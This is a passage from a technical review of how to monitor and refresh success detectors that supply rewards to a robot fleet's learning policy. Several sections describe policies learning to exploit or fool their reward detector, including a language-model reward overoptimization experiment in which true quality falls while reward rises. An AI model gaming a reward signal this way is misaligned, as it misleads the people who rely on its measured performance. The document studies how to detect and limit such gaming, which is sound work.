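Guan and colleagues cite earlier machine learning research showing that a model's wrong labels can reinforce its errors. In a robot fleet, the policy adds a second loop by producing more of the failures that the detector accepts as successes. These failures then become more mislabeled examples for the next detector.

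A model can learn partly from its own predictions if something outside the model sets the final target. eVTA₀ uses a copy's prediction as the target for an earlier moment, and this chain of targets ends at the episode's outcome label. If an older eVTA₀ had supplied that label, none of the targets would be independent of the model, so it matters who labeled the real-robot episodes in RLER.

Using a stronger model to label the episodes breaks the feedback loop only if that model makes different mistakes. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen models accepted about 10% of failures as successes, and the smaller one about 21%. But from the oblique camera, hovers made up 62% of the failures that the larger model accepted, compared with 28% for the smaller one. A detector trained on the larger model's labels would have fewer wrong examples, but most of those from the oblique camera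 would repeat the same mistake of marking a hover as a success.

The detector also won't learn from the successes it rejected if people label only the episodes it accepted.

### Whether to rescore old episodes

After a detector refresh, the fleet's archive still contains the old detector's labels. When the policy trains on old episodes again, it continues to learn from failures mislabeled as successes, even if the current detector would reject them.

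Methods differ on whether to update stored rewards when the model that assigned them changes. According to Wan and colleagues, PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from human comparisons, relabels all stored experience after each update to that model. EvoHIL leaves stored rewards unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues argue gives the learner a stable reward history. But that history can be inconsistent, because two identical outcomes can have different rewards if the robot recorded one before an update and the other after it. The learner then averages the old standard and the new one. EvoHIL's memory holds 200,000 steps, and the two runs that tracked the classifier lasted 40,000 and 100,000 steps, so the earliest rewards probably stayed in use throughout.

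In RLER's second round, the policy trained on only the 50 new episodes, so there were no old scores to correct. This is possible when a round supplies enough data, but it leaves the older examples unused.

Rescoring old episodes helps only if the new detector is more accurate on them than the old one, and a detector tuned to recent failures may not be. Suppose the old detector marks 2.5% of dropped objects and 40% of near misses as successes. The new detector has become worse at recognizing drops and marks 20% of them as successes, but only 2% of near misses.

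| Set of 5,000 failures | Accepted by the old detector | Accepted by the refreshed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 4,000 drops and 1,000 near misses | 500 | 820 |
| Round 5: 1,000 drops and 4,000 near misses | 1,625 | 280 |

The refreshed detector is far better for round 5, but rescoring round 1 with it would add 320 false successes to the archive. An operator should therefore test both detectors on human-labeled episodes from the old round, and rescore that round only if the refreshed detector does better. No detector's verdict should replace a human label. The archive should also record which detector produced each verdict, so that the operator can reverse a bad rescoring.

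Rescoring also doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If the operator continues training the current policy, it starts with behaviors that the old verdicts rewarded. Only a policy retrained from an earlier version gets the full benefit of the corrected labels.

### Comparing rounds when the detector has changed

Refreshing the detector makes the fleet's reported success rates hard to compare across rounds. Suppose the policy succeeds 70% of the time in round 4, and the detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.10, so it accepts 69.5% of episodes. In round 5, the policy improves to 72%, and a stricter detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.02 accepts 65.4%. The reported success rate falls by four points even though the policy and the detector's precision have both improved.

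*RoboCoEvo* contains an example of this difficulty. On the benchmark of long household tasks, the targeted failure types occurred in 73% of the original policy's test episodes, 69% after the first round and 82% after the second. The policy's success rate rose in both rounds. Qi and colleagues used the first set of failure programs for the first two figures and a revised set for the third. The rise to 82% could mean that the policy ran into these problems more often, or that the revised programs covered more types of failure.

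The simplest remedy is to keep one frozen detector as a reference and use it to evaluate every round, regardless of which detector is used in training. In the hypothetical fleet, if the round 4 detector's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 71.2% of round 5 episodes, correctly showing a small improvement. The reference detector shouldn't supply rewards or select training data, because the policy could then learn to exploit it, and its results would no longer be an independent check.

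Coverage shift can bias even a reference detector that plays no part in training. If the remaining failures are harder to detect and the detector's false acceptance rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25, it will accept 75.4% of round 5 episodes. The policy would then seem to have improved by six points instead of two. Only labels that don't come from the detector, such as human judgments on a random sample from each round, can reveal this error.

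However, a modest sample of human-labeled episodes can't measure small gains. With 500 labeled episodes in each round, the 95% interval for the change in success rate is about plus or minus 6 points. That is narrow enough to reveal a large error in the reference detector but too wide to confirm a two-point improvement.

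## How to notice drift and how often to refresh the detector

To notice drift, an operator has to keep labeling new episodes from the current policy. A frozen detector gives the same verdicts on a fixed test set every time, so its score there won't change even if it now accepts most of the current policy's failures as successes.

A fixed test set can also be a poor guide to later errors. Guan and colleagues used theirs to forecast the mix of failures that the detector would accept once the policy was training on the detector's verdicts. Across eight settings, the forecast was slightly less accurate than assuming that the detector accepts every type of failure equally often. The result reversed when the team left out the tray setting whose test set contained only high hovers.

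A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of recording. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, a system in which one judge's accuracy differed by eight points between computer-generated videos and real recordings of the same tasks.

Drift isn't inevitable, though. *Large Reward Models* (2026) tested a fixed reward model that compares two moments of an episode to judge whether the robot made progress. The model was correct 85.2% of the time on episodes from before reinforcement learning and 85.5% on episodes from after it. An average over all moments could hide a change in accuracy on a few rare failures, but the model didn't deteriorate in general.

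*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023), which covers simple control tasks and traffic lights, reports the opposite. A reward model trained on random behavior lost accuracy sharply when a trained policy replaced the random one. An operator can't know in advance which of the two will happen.

### What to measure each round

| Measure | Episodes to label | What it tells the operator |
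|---|---|---|
| True success rate | Random sample of all episodes | Whether the policy is improving |
| Precision | Accepted episodes | The share of good examples in the training data |
| Accepted failures per episode | Accepted episodes | How many bad examples each round adds |
| False acceptance rate, by type of failure | Failures of each type, accepted and rejected | Whether the remaining failures are harder to detect |
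| Recall, overall and for each new strategy | Successes, accepted and rejected | Whether the detector is blocking good behavior |

Guan and colleagues recommend reporting how many episodes each figure is based on and what situations those episodes came from. Wan and colleagues add two checks. The first is how often two human raters agree, since labeling errors can look like detector errors. The second is the detector's error on episodes from both the first and the last policy, labeled in the same way. Raters shouldn't see the detector's output, because it could influence their labels.

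The operator should split these measures by site and by policy version. A new version often reaches some robots before others, so one day's recordings can mix episodes from two policies.

It is usually more efficient to sample accepted and rejected episodes separately. Let A be the share of episodes that the detector accepts, P the share of labeled accepted episodes that succeeded, and Q the share of labeled rejected episodes that succeeded. Then:

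- true success rate: s = A · P + (1 − A) · Q
- recall = A · P / s
- accepted failures per episode = A · (1 − P)
- false acceptance rate = A · (1 − P) / (1 − s)

In the hypothetical fleet with a success rate of 0.9, A is 0.865, P is about 0.988 and Q is one third. From these values, the formulas recover the success rate of 0.90, the recall of 0.95 and the false acceptance rate of 0.10. Without the sample of rejected attempts, the operator would know only the precision and the number of accepted failures.

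### How many labels it takes

Suppose an operator wants to notice a fall in precision from p₁ in one round to p₂ in another. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of accepted episodes to label in each round:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size.

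| Precision falls from 0.95 to | Labeled accepted episodes per round |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 140 |
| 0.90 | 435 |
| 0.93 | about 2,200 |
| 0.94 | about 8,200 |

A fleet can therefore collect enough labels to detect a five-point drop every round, but not a one-point drop. Comparing each round with a fixed standard takes fewer labels than comparing it with another sample. If the operator has decided in advance that precision should be 0.95, about 185 labels are enough to detect a fall to 0.90.

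These numbers assume independent episodes. Episodes from the same robot on the same morning share lighting, objects and wear, so each one provides less information than an independent episode would. If the labels come in groups of ten and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the number of labels required grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 435 to about 830.

Testing every round also produces false alarms. Even if precision stays at 0.95, ten independent tests against that standard have about a 22% chance of at least one significant drop. An operator could label a second sample to confirm a drop before refreshing the detector.

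The false acceptance rate becomes harder to measure as the policy improves, because the policy fails less often. At 97% success, 1,000 random episodes contain only about 30 failures. If the detector accepted three of them, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate would run from roughly 3% to 26%. Splitting those 30 failures by type leaves only a handful in each group.

A person needs about 100 failures from each round to notice a rise in the false acceptance rate from 0.10 to 0.25. The table shows how many randomly chosen episodes they would have to label to find that many failures.

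| True success rate | Random episodes that contain about 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.70 | 333 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 |
| 0.97 | 3,333 |

An operator who can't afford this can at least use the failure rate as an upper limit on accepted failures per episode.

A large drop in recall on a new strategy is much easier to notice if raters record how the robot did the task. Suppose 5% of successes use a new grasp, and the detector's recall is 0.60 on those and 0.95 on the rest. Overall recall falls by less than two points, which would take a large sample to detect. But if raters record which grasp the robot used, about two dozen successes of each kind are enough to see the difference.

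### Cheaper signals and their limits

Staged examples near the boundary of success, such as the low hovers in Guan and colleagues' rim probe, need few labels because the experimenter already knows the outcome. They show where a detector fails, and an operator can use the same set to test every refreshed detector. But like any fixed test set, they can't show whether the policy has started producing more of these failures. Guan and colleagues also caution that their probe doesn't guarantee coverage of later failures.

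Another option is a panel of detectors that the policy has never trained on. Wan and colleagues propose giving the panel the episodes that the training detector accepted, at each checkpoint of the policy, and recording the share that the panel rejects. If the policy has learned to fool only its own detector, this share should rise. They also propose a measure of how much of the apparent improvement is real:

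confirmed share = Δ_panel / Δ_training

Δ_training and Δ_panel are the changes in average score from the first policy to the last, as measured by the training detector and the panel. If acceptance rises from 52% to 80% on the training detector but only from 50% to 64% on the panel, Δ_panel / Δ_training is 0.14 / 0.28, so the panel confirms half of the gain. The ratio becomes unstable when Δ_training is small, which makes it least useful once a policy has leveled off. Wan and colleagues propose this protocol for robots but don't report running it. They cite language-model research in which an independent panel failed to confirm gains from a weak checker, and the gap grew as training continued.

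A panel of detectors can make the same mistakes as the training detector. The detectors that Guan and colleagues tested tended to err together when they used the same camera, so adding more detectors that use that camera may help little.

A panel can also miss a real fall in precision because of coverage shift. Suppose it rejects 5% of the true successes among accepted episodes and 60% of the false ones. If precision falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the share of accepted episodes it rejects should rise from 7.8% to 10.5%. But if the false successes in the later round are harder to detect and the panel rejects only 30% of them, it rejects 7.5% of accepted episodes, nearly the same share as before, even though false successes have doubled from 5% to 10% of accepted episodes.

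A different kind of test looks for changes in the images without judging success. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a small neural network to guess which of two episodes is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can only guess correctly half the time. The method works like this:

1. Pair each new episode with a randomly chosen old one that the network hasn't seen.
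2. Have the network guess which is newer.
3. Update a running score: M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n, where S is the number of correct guesses and n the number of pairs.
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 100.
5. Add the new episode to the training data and update the network.

Each correct guess multiplies M by about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. If nothing has changed, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A network that always guessed correctly would trigger the alarm after 13 episodes, and one that was right 80% of the time would take about 26. Below about 62% accuracy, M tends to shrink, so the test could miss a subtle change.

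Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway and on a free-floating robot in a laboratory. It detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than an earlier method, and it raised an alarm before a failure in every experiment that included a change. They argue that watching the inputs can give earlier warning than watching the success rate, because a bolt, for example, can loosen for weeks before it falls out.

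However, the test detects changes in the images and does not measure whether verdicts have become worse. A retrained policy is supposed to move differently, so a test on whole episodes could trigger an alarm after every successful round of training. It could also fail to detect that one kind of near miss has risen from 1% to 2% of episodes, because the other 98% look the same as before. A fleet could run the test on only the first image of each episode, before the robot moves. An alarm would then suggest a change in the lighting, the camera or the objects, which someone could check before suspecting the policy.

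### Guarantees that hold for only one policy

Some detectors have a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, a method that uses labeled examples to limit how often a model makes a given error. Suppose a person labels 99 failures from the current policy, and the operator accepts only episodes that score above the 95th lowest of the 99 scores. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It is accepted only if it ranks in the top five, so the false acceptance rate is at most 5% on average.

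The guarantee holds however good or bad the detector is, as long as new failures come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Retraining the policy violates that condition because it changes the mix of failures. A threshold that lets through 1% of dropped objects and 21% of near misses has a false acceptance rate of 5% when 80% of failures are drops, but 17% when 80% are near misses.

Wan and colleagues make the same point about robot judges in general. Filtering episodes by the judge's scores also breaks the guarantee, because the remaining episodes are no longer a random sample. Some newer methods recalibrate as labels arrive, but they guarantee only the long-run error rate, not the rate in any particular round.

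To restore the guarantee, an operator has to label failures from the new policy. If that policy succeeds 97% of the time, finding 99 failures by random sampling takes about 3,300 episodes. The number of episodes needed rises as the policy improves, because failures become rarer.

### What should trigger a refresh

Refreshing the detector at a fixed interval is the easiest schedule to plan because the operator knows in advance how much labeling to pay for. *RoboCoEvo*, for instance, revised its failure programs every round. But a fixed interval wastes money when little has changed, and it can leave a bad detector in use for several rounds after a sudden change. The interval can also lengthen over time. For traffic lights, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* used intervals that grow by a factor of 1.3, which makes sense if the policy changes most at the start.

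Waiting for a measured drop avoids unnecessary refreshes, but it requires labels every round and means refreshing late. With 435 labels per round, the operator has a one-in-five chance of missing a fall in precision from 0.95 to 0.90. In a fleet that accepts 8,650 episodes per round, each round of delay would add about 430 extra false successes to the training data.

A learned rule can decide whether the drop justifies an update. *AMUSE* (2024), which doesn't involve robots, trains a program to decide when to refit a simple classifier. The program's reward for an update is the gain in accuracy minus a fixed penalty, so a larger penalty leads to fewer updates. A robot fleet would need labeled episodes to calculate that gain.

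The operator can also refresh the detector whenever something important changes, such as the tasks, the cameras, the grippers or the policy's strategy. The operator often knows about these changes in advance and doesn't have to wait for accuracy to drop. They could run the new policy for a few hundred episodes, label them and refresh the detector before using its verdicts for training. If the detector supplies the reward, the operator could also use these labels to compare mean scores before training, as *CriticHack* does. But this approach misses gradual drift, and a new strategy may go unnoticed unless someone watches the recordings.

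The three approaches work best together. A reasonable default is to refresh after every known change, label a sample each round to catch unexpected changes, and set a maximum interval between refreshes in case the samples miss a slow decline. A new detector should replace the old one only if it does better on the latest episodes, which is a stricter requirement than EvoHIL's acceptance test.

### A simple formula for the interval

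If precision falls at a steady rate, it is possible to calculate the best interval. Let C be the cost of one refresh and g the precision lost per round without one. Let h be the harm per round of losing one full unit of precision, in the same currency as C. If the operator refreshes every T rounds, precision is on average about gT/2 below its level after a refresh. The cost per round is then:

cost(T) = C/T + hgT/2

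The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + hg/2, to zero gives:

T = √(2C / (g · h))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refresh costs $2,000, precision falls by 0.01 per round, and each 0.01 of lost precision costs $400 per round in wasted training and bad deliveries. Then h is $40,000 and T = √(4,000 / 400) ≈ 3.2 rounds.

| Refresh every | Refresh cost per round | Cost of lost precision per round | Total |
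|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| 3 rounds | $667 | $600 | $1,267 |
| 4 rounds | $500 | $800 | $1,300 |
| 10 rounds | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

The exact interval matters little. Waiting 50% longer than the optimum raises the total cost by only 8%, and an estimate of g that is four times too high only halves the interval. A rough estimate of g is therefore good enough. Even that is hard to get from a few rounds. In this example, detecting the one-point loss between two consecutive rounds would take about 8,200 labels in each, so the operator would have to estimate g from a trend over many rounds.

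The value of g should be the gap between the old detector and a refreshed one, not the change since round 1. If the fleet takes on harder tasks, precision falls even for an up-to-date detector, and refreshing won't recover that part of the loss. If the gap doesn't grow, the formula gives an infinite interval.

The formula doesn't work for sudden changes. Suppose precision holds steady for nine rounds, then drops by 0.20 in the tenth because a camera moved. The average loss is 0.02 per round, so the formula gives a refresh interval of 2.2 rounds. The operator would run about four refreshes that accomplish nothing, and might still use the bad detector for two rounds after the camera moves. A single refresh right after the move would take less work and fix the problem sooner.

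The formula also leaves out any harm that continues after the operator refreshes the detector. In a fleet, false successes have already changed the policy by then, so waiting does more harm than the formula includes, and the best interval is probably shorter than the one it gives.

### Whether repeated refreshing settles down

Each refresh of the detector changes the policy's training, which changes the episodes used for the next refresh. This cycle could go on forever, or the detector and the policy could settle into a stable state. The closest theory is performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later have to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

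They describe retraining as a sequence of models. If θ_t is the model in round t and D(θ_t) is the data that result from using it, the next model is the one with the lowest average error on those data:

θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the error of model θ on example z. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

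ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, which must be positive so that there is a single best model. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. After five rounds, at most about 3% of the original distance remains if this factor is 0.5, and at most about 59% if it is 0.9.

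Retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions doesn't hold. In one example, the correct prediction is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A robot fleet could get into a similar cycle if the operator trains each new detector only on the latest round. Once the policy stops hovering, the next detector can stop rejecting hovers, and the policy can start hovering again. No study has reported such a cycle in robots.

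The conditions are hard to check for a real detector, and some probably don't hold. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without it, but only under a stricter limit on how much the data can change in response to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that threshold decisions can make the data change abruptly after a tiny change in the model. A success detector makes this kind of decision when it keeps an episode that scores 0.51 and discards one that scores 0.49. The effect may average out over thousands of episodes, but nobody seems to have measured how sensitive a robot fleet's data is to changes in the detector.

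Farina and Perdomo also give a method that does not need these conditions. Instead of always using the latest model, the operator picks one at random from all the models trained so far. If the training method does nearly as well over time as the best single model, this random mixture approaches stability however the data respond to the models. The result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, which suits a fleet whose policy still reflects what earlier detectors rewarded.

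A stable detector can still be inaccurate. If its camera can't distinguish a low hover from a success, it may accept every low hover. The theory also assumes that each round's data come with correct outcomes, so it provides no assurance about a detector trained on its own verdicts.

An operator can look for signs that the detector is settling by running each new version on the same archive of episodes and measuring the share of verdicts that change. If 8%, 4% and 2% change in three successive refreshes, the detector is probably settling. If the figure stays around 8%, the detector may be cycling or adjusting to a policy that keeps changing.

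### What experiments say about timing

No published robot study appears to have compared different refresh intervals for a success detector. Several studies varied other intervals, which are easy to confuse with it:

- *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied how often the policy learns while the robot works. Updating every 8 steps worked better than every 1, 4 or 16.
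- *Large Reward Models* varied how often a fixed reward model scores the robot. Scoring every 10 steps did about as well as every 5, at half the cost, while waiting 16 steps gave worse average results for one type of reward.
- Wu and colleagues varied how often they updated the copy of eVTA₀ that supplies its training targets. Updating every 16 training steps gave the best overall results, and longer gaps made the targets stale.

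None of these intervals tells an operator how many rounds a detector can go without new labels.

The best experimental evidence on repeated refreshing comes from language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, true quality usually rises for a while and then often falls, even as the reward keeps rising. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested whether refreshing the reward model prevents this decline.

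The experiment used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model chose the better answer in each pair, and the small reward model trained on those choices. The policy then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps.

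Refreshing helped a great deal. Policies that moved far from their starting point ended up with negative scores from the large model in the first round, but by the fourth round, policies that moved equally far kept positive scores. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method.

Wolf and colleagues also compared training sets for the reward model. Using all the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest round or a mixed sample of constant size. By the last round, the full set was up to four times the size of the others, so part of its advantage probably came from the amount of data. Averaging the scores of all past reward models was no better than using the latest one, which suggests that keeping old models isn't a substitute for keeping old data. This doesn't contradict Farina and Perdomo, whose method picks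 one model at random instead of averaging.

The most relevant result for timing is that once a policy had learned to exploit the reward model, it didn't recover when each round continued from the previous policy, even though the reward model kept getting new labels. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it couldn't build on earlier progress. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest policy produced steady improvement but couldn't rescue the worst runs.

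The experiments used small language models and simulated raters, and Wolf and colleagues refreshed the reward model once per round without trying other intervals. That model ranked answers, whereas a success detector judges whether a robot finished a task. Still, the results are a reason to refresh the detector before a policy has trained for long on bad verdicts, and to keep a copy of the policy from before each round in case the refresh comes too late.
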